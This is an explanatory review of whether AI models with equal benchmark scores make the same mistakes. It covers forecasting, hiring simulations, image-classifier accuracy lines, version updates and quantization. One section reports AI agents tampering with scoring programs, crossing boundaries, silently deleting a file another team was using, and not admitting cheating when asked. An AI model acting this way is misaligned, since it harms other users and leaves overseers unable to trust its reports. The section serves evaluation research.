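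The three models' errors were correlated, at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise", but the correlation exaggerates their similarity because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters make guesses that have nothing to do with each other or with events. If their guesses have a standard deviation of 0.2 and half of the events happen, their errors correlate at

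0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2²) = 0.86

The 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes, which both errors share. Although their guesses are unrelated, these forecasters would look more alike than the three models.

The human forecasts on Metaculus are a better baseline, with a mean squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If the human forecasts were as good as the evidence allowed, and each model differed from them independently of the other models, the models' errors would still correlate at about 0.5. The observed correlation was 0.77, so the models probably share mistakes, though far fewer than the raw figure suggests. This estimate is rough, partly because the models may have known some outcomes.

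### What rival developers have in common

Spiro suggests that the models err alike because they learned from the same public writing. Even before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated the chance of "yes" most on the same topics as the models, such as technology. Across five topics, the correlation between human and model bias was 0.87. This fits the idea that models learn common human errors, but five topics are too few to establish it (p = 0.053).

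In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study, changing the data recipe had little effect on which prompts small models failed on. This suggests that a developer can't make a model fail differently just by filtering the text differently. It doesn't rule out shared data as a cause of shared failures, because different selections of text can still contain the same common beliefs.

A shared architecture is another possible cause. Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon3 transformer with a Falcon3 model that uses Mamba, a design without attention, and compared both with Llama 3.1, a transformer from another developer. The table gives κₚ before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions.

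| Pair | What they share | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 transformer and Falcon3 Mamba | Developer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | Design | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | Neither | 0.017 | 0.067 |

Goel and colleagues infer that design may matter less than training data and later tuning, but their figures only partly support this. Before tuning, the most similar pair was the Falcon3 transformer and the Mamba model from the same developer. After tuning, it was the two transformers, Falcon3 and Llama, and the Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama as Falcon3 was. Results were similar with a Mistral model in place of Llama, but tests of a single Mamba family can't show how other designs would behave.

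Instruction tuning made every pair of models more alike. Across the wider set of models, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among tuned models than among untuned ones. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because developers use similar instruction data. Some developers also train on text from other companies' models, which could pass one model's mistakes directly to another. Nobody has tested this by training otherwise identical versions of these models with and without such text.

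One pair of models looks closely related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the MMLU questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. They know of no public link between the two. Similar web data alone is unlikely to explain this agreement. One model may derive from the other, or both from a common source, but which of these is true can't be determined from test results. A buyer who chose these two models for diversity would have gained almost none on this benchmark.

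### Similar on the inside

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when their designs and data differ. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares 58 models, argues that this convergence is towards the structure of language. If models represent a question in the same way, they might also share misunderstandings of it.

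Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They used 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two with about 70 billion as a check. For each pair, they recorded the models' internal values in tables X and Y, with one row per problem, and calculated

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

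The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the problems form the same pattern inside both models, apart from rotation and scale, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

The similarity was mostly in the models' early processing of a problem. CKA averaged 0.875 up to the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. The models' internal representations were also more similar when both were wrong (0.959) than when both were right (0.897). But this similarity doesn't appear to explain identical errors, since pairs that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

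Usama and Chang deleted the part of each model's internal values that best predicted whether its answer would be right. This changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a broader test. Many models can therefore share a feature that has little effect on their answers.

In mathematics, however, the pattern reversed, with a lower CKA on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Untrained models also had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Usama and Chang take this as a sign that much of the similarity comes from shared design. It may also reflect a known weakness of CKA, which can come close to its maximum when there are few inputs compared with the number of internal values. Converging representations may still cause shared mistakes, but this study gives little reason to think they are the main cause.

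### Errors in the answer key

Some apparent shared mistakes may come from errors in a benchmark's answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong for the same choice. This affects accurate models most, because they make few real errors.

Suppose 3% of the official answers on a four-option test are wrong, and two equally accurate models otherwise fail independently and pick wrong options at random. The table shows how often the models give the same answer when the test marks both wrong.

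| True accuracy of each model | Correct answer key | 3% of key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 36% |
| 80% | 33% | 50% |
| 95% | 33% | 89% |

A few bad questions can make shared mistakes appear to rise sharply with accuracy, even among models that share no real mistakes. Ambiguous questions have a similar effect if capable models all prefer the same defensible reading. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: more accurate models may favor wrong answers that are closer to the truth.

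The available evidence suggests that bad questions explain only part of the pattern. Bad questions should be concentrated among those that the fewest models get "right", but Goel and colleagues found that similarity was nearly constant across difficulty levels and rose only slightly for the hardest questions. A faulty key also can't easily account for a pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra, unless more than a fifth of MMLU's key is wrong. A firmer test would be to have experts correct the key and then recalculate the agreement between models.

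### When researchers swap one model for another

Researchers increasingly use language models to score essays or label documents, and may pick any model with a good benchmark score. To show why this is risky, Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patients, some of whom took a new drug that raises the risk of a side effect. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of the analysis. Three simulated AI annotators read the patients' records and marked who had the side effect.

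| Annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more cases among patients on the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more cases among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Two annotators had nearly equal accuracy, but one's estimate was almost four times the other's. Their errors, 0.63 and 0.43, were both larger than the 0.38 error of the less accurate annotator, whose mistakes were random. An estimate of a difference between groups depends on whether an annotator's mistakes are more common in one group, which overall accuracy does not measure.

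Yang and Wang then reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 US primary schools. Trained people had scored the pupils' essays on social studies, and the programme had improved the scores by 0.44 standard deviations. Eight language models scored the same essays by the same rubric. All eight found a positive effect, but its size ranged from 0.19 standard deviations with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B, which is 84% larger.

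Models that agreed more closely with the human graders did not always produce an effect closer to the original 0.44. Gpt-oss-120B's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.73, but produced a modest effect. Gemma-3-27B's scores came closest to the original effect, with a correlation of only 0.65.

If the human scores are right, all eight models underestimated the programme's effect, though by different amounts, so averaging their estimates would still have given a figure below 0.44. A researcher who tried several models and found a positive effect with all of them would have had good reason to believe the effect was real, but little basis for stating its size.

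In a second reanalysis, even the direction of the result depended on which model labelled the data. A study of Russian state television had found that news reports linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad, with a difference in probability of about 0.24. Labels from Gpt-oss-20B and Gpt-oss-120B reproduced this finding, while labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite result. Gemma-3-27B and Gpt-oss-120B gave different labels to half of the reports.

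These cases show what can go wrong when a model is chosen carelessly, but not strictly what can go wrong when one model replaces another with the same score. Olmo-3-7B is much smaller than Gemma-3-27B, and Yang and Wang do not show that the two have equal benchmark scores. The simulation gives clearer evidence for the narrower point about equal accuracy.

### When every employer uses a similar model

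If every employer screens applicants with a similar model, someone whom one model underrates may be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated this by having each of 20 models from five developers rate every pairing of 60 real CVs and 30 real job descriptions.

In the first simulation, all employers advertised the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model ranked highest. With 20 employers, 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% of applicants would get no interview if each employer ranked them at random, and 75% would get none if all employers used the same ranking. When the employers used 20 different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Restricting employers to the newest model from each developer, or to models from a single developer, raised this share somewhat, but far less than giving every employer the same model.

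This figure measures agreement rather than shared error. Twenty perfect models would all choose the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%, so some of the exclusion may be deserved. Kim and colleagues also measured how the models' ratings differed from people's ratings, and found that these differences correlated at about 0.65 between models. As with the forecasts, each model's difference is calculated from the same human rating, which raises the correlation.

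In the second simulation, each employer could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. The similarity of the models no longer affected how many people were hired, but it did affect who got which job. Employers' chance of hiring the applicants whom people rated highest was lowest when all employers used the same randomly chosen model. It was highest when they used the newest models, because these were individually more accurate, even though they were more alike than randomly selected models.

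Applicants who found work fared better when all employers used one model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could take the job they liked most. Sending many applications also helped less. With random rankings, an applicant who applied to 30 employers was about seven times as likely to find work as one who applied to a single employer. With one shared model, the applicant was only about twice as likely, because every employer would judge them the same way.

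Similar models harm the people they underrate and help some of those they favour. The simulation can't show how large these effects are in a real labour market, where employers advertise different jobs and also interview candidates.

### Equal capability, different conduct

Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmark questions or familiar kinds of task. Two leading models show how much equal scorers can differ in behaviour that their scores don't cover. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

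Models with nearly equal scores on such an index can have opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, the two companies' previous models. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a measure that a capabilities index leaves out. The rate is averaged over 25 scenarios, and cheating includes tampering with the scoring program or crossing a boundary to finish the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that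 another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. The two models were roughly equal in capability, but at least 80% of Claude Fable 5.2's cheating had no counterpart in GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, even if GPT-6.2 Astra cheated only in scenarios where Claude Fable 5.2 also did.

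Both rates are low, so the fivefold ratio between them is uncertain. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single case of cheating. No whole number of runs out of 125 gives 4.1%, so the test must include more variants. Even so, repeated runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, so a few scenarios could account for most of the gap.

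The gap is also small compared with others in the same test. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while its newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Two models from the same developer can therefore differ far more in how often they cheat than two models from rival developers.

A model can have a fault even if it rarely shows it in one set of scenarios. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. A company that replaced one of these models with another would still have to guard against cheating, even if the new model cheated less often or on different tasks.

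## Whether ordinary test scores predict off-distribution scores

Two image classifiers that score the same on an ordinary test often score nearly the same on unfamiliar photographs, even when one is a modern neural network and the other a much older kind of program. This is the best evidence that systems that match on tests behave alike elsewhere, but two classifiers that fail equally often may still fail on different photographs.

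### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied more than 3,000 trained models. They scored each model on an ordinary test and on a shifted test, whose images differed in some way from the training images. They then plotted each model as a dot, with ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. If ordinary accuracy were a poor guide to shifted accuracy, the dots would form a cloud. For many shifts, they fell almost exactly on a line:

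Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so a gain of one percentage point raises the transformed score more near 100% than near 50%.

One shifted test was CIFAR-10.1, a set of small photographs that other researchers had collected in almost the same way as those in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) later estimated a at 0.842 and b at −0.216 for these two tests. With these values, a model that scores 80% on CIFAR-10 should score about 69% on CIFAR-10.1, a model at 90% about 81%, and a model at 95% about 88%.

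The table shows how well a line fitted the scores for some of the shifts. R² is the share of the variation in the transformed shifted scores that the line accounts for.

| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet to a newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
| Fog added to CIFAR-10 | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
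| The same, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's design, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line relating ordinary test scores to off-distribution scores. Even simple methods that label a photograph by finding similar ones in the training data followed the same line as neural networks.

A high R² is easier to reach when the models range from poor to excellent. For two models with equal ordinary scores, the gap on the shifted test depends on how far each model's dot lies from the line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as CIFAR-10.1, no model trained in the usual way on the original data lies more than one percentage point from the line. If so, two models with equal ordinary scores differ by at most two points on the shifted test.

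### Shifts that break the line

Models that all scored about 95% on ordinary tissue slides scored from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's scores over ten training runs, so the random seed doesn't explain all of it.

Adding random noise independently to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 photographs also weakened the linear relationship between ordinary and off-distribution scores, giving an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to vary together.

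They offer a simple mathematical model that accounts for some of this. Suppose the inputs of two classes form two round clouds in a space with d dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and the clouds' width by γ, and also moves the centres a little in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, the slope a is α/γ, and the likely deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. This is because a small move in a random direction almost certainly has little effect on any given classifier when the space has many dimensions. But an adversary who knows the classifiers can pick a direction that harms one but not another, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their two random-feature networks.

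### How shared failures can produce a line

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, attribute the linear trend between ordinary and shifted test accuracy to similarity between models. For every pair among 66 ImageNet classifiers, they counted how often the less accurate model was right where the more accurate one was wrong. This happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. They prove that accuracies must lie close to a line if better models are right on nearly all the images that worse models are, and if the shift doesn't greatly change how often each combination of successes and failures occurs.

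Their measurements also limit how much two models' failures can differ on the newly collected version of ImageNet. For any three models, the frequency of each combination of results in which some were right and others wrong was at most 1.38 times its frequency on the original test, plus 0.8 percentage points. Cases where one particular model is right and another is wrong include two such combinations, because the third model can be right or wrong. If these cases made up 9% of the original test, they could therefore make up at most 0.09 × 1.38 + 2 × 0.008 ≈ 14% of the new one.

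Two models that score 75% on ImageNet should score about 63% on the new version. Each then fails on 37% of the images, and they must both fail on at least 23%, compared with 14% if their failures were independent. On this mild shift, models with equal scores share most of their failures. The proof doesn't work in reverse, because scores on the two tests can fall along a line even when models don't fail alike.

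### Agreement on the line

Finding the accuracy line for a new hospital or camera normally requires labeling new images, which can be expensive. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without labels. They measured how often two neural networks gave the same answer and plotted each pair as a dot, with agreement on ordinary images on one axis and agreement on shifted images on the other. Agreement followed a tight line whenever accuracy did, and only then. The two lines had almost the same slope and height. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line had a = 0.857 and b = −0.205.

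A developer can therefore run several networks on unlabelled images, record how often each pair agrees, and fit a line to the results. If the points lie close to the line, the developer can estimate each network's off-distribution accuracy by putting its ordinary accuracy into the line's formula. For a network that scores 90% on CIFAR-10, this predicts 81.4% on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 80.6% from the accuracy line.

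A refined version of the method had an average error of 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points on seven of the eight shifts where the line fit closely, and 3.9 points on the eighth. The error was about 5 points on the tissue slides and wildlife photographs, where the line fit loosely. Baek and colleagues couldn't explain why the two lines coincide, and they saw it in neural networks but not in the other kinds of classifier they tried.

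*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out that the method depends on the networks failing differently. Accuracy falls on shifted inputs, so agreement must fall too for the lines to match. Agreement often didn't fall enough when the researchers lightly trained many copies of one pretrained model for a new task. Copies that differed only in the order or selection of training examples agreed almost as often on shifted inputs as on ordinary ones, even though their accuracy fell, so they must have been wrong together more often. The lines matched again when the researchers gave each copy's final layer different random starting weights.

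Products that several companies build by lightly adapting the same pretrained model may therefore share more off-distribution failures than separately trained networks do.

### When better ordinary scores go with worse shifted scores

In some cases, models with higher ordinary scores have lower shifted scores. Suppose the background of a photograph indicates the right label in 95% of ordinary photographs but only 5% of shifted ones, while the object's shape indicates it in 90% of both. A model that relies only on shape scores 90% on both tests. A model that relies only on background scores 95% on the ordinary test and 5% on the shifted one. A third model that uses background for a random half of the photographs and shape for the rest scores 92.5% and 47.5%. Relying more on background therefore raises a model's ordinary score and lowers its shifted score.

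In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this also happens with real data. They took ten networks that other researchers had trained on the tissue slides with different seeds, and retrained each one's last layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, accuracy on the new hospital's slides fell as accuracy on ordinary slides rose. The pattern was clearer in a second set of models trained to rely on different features. They also found inverse relations in four of five other datasets. In one of these, models sort scientific abstracts by subject, and the training and shifted test data come from different periods.

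Earlier studies missed the inverse relation partly because of how they chose models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the relation disappeared. The dots formed a vertical line because the models had similar ordinary scores but widely varying shifted scores. A developer who always keeps the version with the best ordinary score can likewise discard the versions that would have done best at the new hospital.

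Errors in the training data can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation between ordinary and off-distribution scores. Studies that select models by ordinary score can't detect inverse relations, so it is hard to say how common they are.

### Language models on several unfamiliar tests

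Most of this work concerns image classifiers from 2022 or earlier. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2. They used a small number of examples to train the models to judge whether one sentence implies another, then tested them on sentence pairs from seven other datasets. The table shows some results for the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. Guessing would score 50%.

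| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary test) | 96% | 98% |
| MNLI, many kinds of text | 86% | 84% |
| RTE, mostly news | 71% | 71% |
| SciTail, science questions | 77% | 61% |
| PAWS, pairs with nearly the same words | 50% | 70% |

OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 on the fourth dataset and 20 points lower on the fifth, but a tester who used only the first three might conclude that the models were interchangeable. Boglioni and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of these tests were in the models' pretraining data, which might explain part of the difference.

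At regular points in each model's training for the task, they also calculated how much better or worse it did on each shifted test than its ordinary score would predict, and correlated these differences between tests. Some pairs of tests had positive correlations and others negative ones, and the same pair could have either sign depending on the model, so doing unexpectedly well on one shifted test was not a reliable sign of doing so on another. If the models were acquiring a general ability to handle unfamiliar inputs, the correlations should mostly have been positive.

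### Rewording the same question

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about a narrower kind of change. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets and asked each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, the worked examples in the prompt and the randomness of the output, and sometimes adding noise to the text. A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

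Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. In one task, the nine models labelled film reviews positive or negative, with the question put in 24 different ways for each review. All nine scored between 95% and 97%, and they gave the same answer all 24 times for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If a model with 96% accuracy made its errors at random, it would label only 0.96²⁴ ≈ 38% of reviews correctly all 24 times. The errors therefore clustered on particular reviews.

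Much of the overall relation probably comes from the contrast between easy and hard datasets. Two models with nearly equal scores on one dataset can still differ in robustness. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

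All 24 versions contain the same question, so the experiment doesn't test new subjects, new tasks or unfamiliar kinds of documents. It also leaves out closed models and open-ended tasks, such as writing a program. Because more consistent answers score higher, a model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times counts as robust.

### Agents on unfamiliar tasks

An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used results from eight agent benchmarks to predict an agent's overall result on a benchmark from a subset of its tasks. When the agents used software that hadn't been used to choose the subset, the best methods still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Predictions of the scores themselves were less accurate, with R² falling from 0.90 to 0.65. Such predictions are therefore more reliable for choosing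 between agents than for estimating an agent's failure rate. The subset and the full benchmark also contain the same kinds of task, so these results provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar ones.

Rankings are less stable when the evaluation changes. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 149 teams, whose agents handled industrial maintenance problems. For 20 teams in the planning part, the correlation between public rankings and rankings on a hidden evaluation was 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order. Their average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden evaluation. For 13 teams in the task-execution part, the correlation was −0.13, but with so few teams the uncertainty interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45.

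Test scores seem to predict scores on another task much better when the two tasks are similar. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests how well models use images in agent tasks. Its ranking of models correlated at only 0.44 to 0.67 with rankings on three general benchmarks. But the ranking on its spatial planning tasks correlated at 0.895 with an interactive benchmark of similar skills, across 12 models. *APTBench* (2025) reports weak and mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks and agent benchmarks. These correlations depend on which models the researchers compare, since models with nearly equal general scores could rank in almost any order on another test. Still, general benchmarks predict agents' results much less reliably than CIFAR-10 predicts results on CIFAR-10.1.

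### On the line with no shared failures

Even when the accuracy line fits perfectly, it predicts only how many inputs a system fails on, not which ones. Suppose image classifiers A and B each score 90% on CIFAR-10. The line predicts that both will score 80.6% on CIFAR-10.1, so each fails on 194 of 1,000 new photographs. Both could lie exactly on the line and still share no failures on CIFAR-10.1, for example if A failed on 194 photographs taken from unusual angles and B on 194 others with cluttered backgrounds.

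| A's and B's failures | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely different | 0 | 388 | 612 |
| Independent | 38 | 312 | 650 |
| On the same photographs | 194 | 0 | 806 |

The accuracy line is the same in all three rows, and the failure rate stays at 19.4% if the company that uses A replaces it with B. In the top row, though, B mislabels 194 photographs that A labelled correctly.

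The top row could not occur if A and B followed the agreement line. Two models that each score 90% must agree on at least 80% of ordinary photographs, and the line then predicts that they agree on at least about 70% of the new ones, but A and B agree on only 61% in the top row. If they agreed on 90% of the ordinary photographs, the line would predict 81% agreement on the new ones. Each model would then share at least 101 of its 194 failures with the other, but could still fail on up to 93 photographs that the other gets right. Networks that follow both lines therefore share some failures, though possibly only about half.

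### Decisions that need only the failure rate

Two models can therefore have the same predictable failure rate but make different errors, and for some decisions the rate is enough. A company that expects 50,000 photographs a month from a new camera can plan for about 9,700 wrong labels with either A or B, and hire enough people to check and correct the output. It can also decide whether either model meets a limit on the overall error rate. If every error costs the same and nothing else depends on which photographs are mislabeled, it can choose the cheaper model.

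These decisions still require evidence that the line applies to the new camera. The company also needs to know which inputs each system fails on if some errors are more serious than others, if its staff have learned to work around A's weak points, or if it wants B to catch A's mistakes.

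## How to test, replace and combine systems that score alike

A hospital with two equally accurate eye-scan models may want to know how well each will work with a new camera, whether it can replace one with the other, and whether running both would catch more mistakes. It can't answer any of these questions from the equal scores, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

### Writing down the required behaviour

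D'Amour and colleagues base their stress tests on a contract, an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test could prove false. "The model is reliable" is too vague to be a contract. "The diagnosis doesn't depend on which camera took the photograph" is specific enough, and the hospital can check it in several ways:

- A *shifted* evaluation scores the model on photographs from a camera that supplied no training data.
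- A *stratified* evaluation splits an ordinary test by camera, or by patients' age, and compares the scores.
- A *contrastive* evaluation uses photographs of the same eyes from two cameras and counts how often the diagnosis changes.

The contrastive test best isolates the effect of the camera because the patients stay the same. It also needs no doctor's diagnosis, since it only checks whether two photographs of one eye get the same answer, as they should. But a model that calls every eye healthy would pass, so the hospital also needs to test accuracy.

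If a model breaks the contract, retraining it with new random seeds helps show whether the fault comes from the training method and data or only from that copy. But an occasional fault can easily be absent from a few copies. If a fault appears in one training run out of five, there is a 33% chance that none of five copies has it, and a developer needs 14 copies to bring that chance below 5%.

Comparing two training methods also requires several copies trained with different random seeds. In simulations by Sanchez and colleagues, scores had a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds. With that much variation, one method had to lead by more than three points before the researchers could be confident it was better.

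A contract covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to write down. A stress test must also resemble conditions that users could meet, for the same reason that an accelerated life test must not introduce new kinds of failure. If developers keep choosing the models that do best on a stress test, the test gradually becomes an ordinary benchmark.

### When only one training run exists

Madaan and colleagues trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy took about 15,000 chip-hours on high-end chips, or about 150,000 for all ten. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would need about 1.5 million chip-hours per copy, or 15 million for ten. Few developers would use that much computing time to train nine extra models they don't intend to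 release.

Repeating only the last stages of training takes much less compute than repeating all of it, but it can miss most of the variation. Chang and colleagues' models failed on nearly the same jailbreaks when they shared a pretraining run. A developer could instead train several small models with the same recipe. But the largest models in that study had only 1 billion parameters, so differences between small models may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

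Testing a model from a single training run can show how that model behaves, which is what its users need to know, but the results don't support claims about the training method.

### Requalifying a part and updating a model

A chip maker that moves production to another factory can't assume that its old test results still apply. AEC-Q100, the car industry's qualification standard for chips, lists which tests to repeat after each kind of change, such as a new site or packaging material. For a new chip, the main life test runs 77 units from each of three lots at high temperature, typically for 1,000 hours, and allows no failures. If all 231 units survive, a buyer can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of such chips would fail the test. Suppliers usually announce changes in advance so that customers can run their own tests.

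Companies that use AI models often skip these steps. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes a common practice of changing only the model's name in existing software and assuming the newer version is better at everything. In its tests of models that judge whether a search result is relevant to a query, GPT-5 mini got 28.0% of GPT-4o mini's correct judgements wrong with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A general test by the developer therefore can't replace a test with the customer's own prompt.

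Going back to an old version also loses some correct judgements. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but going back to Llama 3 would have lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small open models question by question. The table shows the results on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions.

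| Update | Change in score (points) | Right answers before | Of these, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 (28%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29%) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 (27%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (25%) |

New versions get almost the same share of the old version's right answers wrong, whether the overall score fell slightly or rose by 14 points. Lucky guesses probably explain much of this. Llama 3 got only 32% of these questions right, and most have ten options. If it knew 24% of the answers and guessed the rest, about a quarter of its right answers were lucky guesses. A new version that guessed afresh would lose nine-tenths of those, or about 22% of all the right answers. On school mathematics problems, where guessing rarely helps, the loss ranged from 2.6% (Qwen 2.5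 to Qwen 3) to 23.6% (Mistral).

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of inputs that seemed most at risk back to the old version. Only one of the three cases they report in detail clearly gained. The old version of Gemma recovered 5 of 17 lost programming tasks but got others wrong, for a net gain of about three tasks out of 164.

### When the score stays the same and the answers change

Developers often make a trained model cheaper to run through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization schemes and found that accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points. Yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

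*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) gives the arithmetic behind this. If L is the share of items that go from right to wrong and G is the share that go from wrong to right, then

flip rate = L + G

change in accuracy = G − L

When L and G are both 6%, accuracy doesn't change at all, but 12% of answers have flipped.

Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. Compression slightly shifts these probabilities, which is most likely to change the answer when the margin is small, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of right ones.

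Suppose that model started with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It would lose 30 of them, and about 53 of its 400 wrong answers would change. If it picked randomly among the three other options, about 18 of those 53 would become right. Its accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers had switched between right and wrong. In practice, more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right, because the correct option is often the model's second choice.

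Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) object in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that answers also flip when the model hasn't changed. Rounding differences between chips, or between groups of requests processed together, can change some answers. The paper cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which such differences changed the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. A flip rate therefore means little until a tester compares it with the rate between two runs of the unchanged model.

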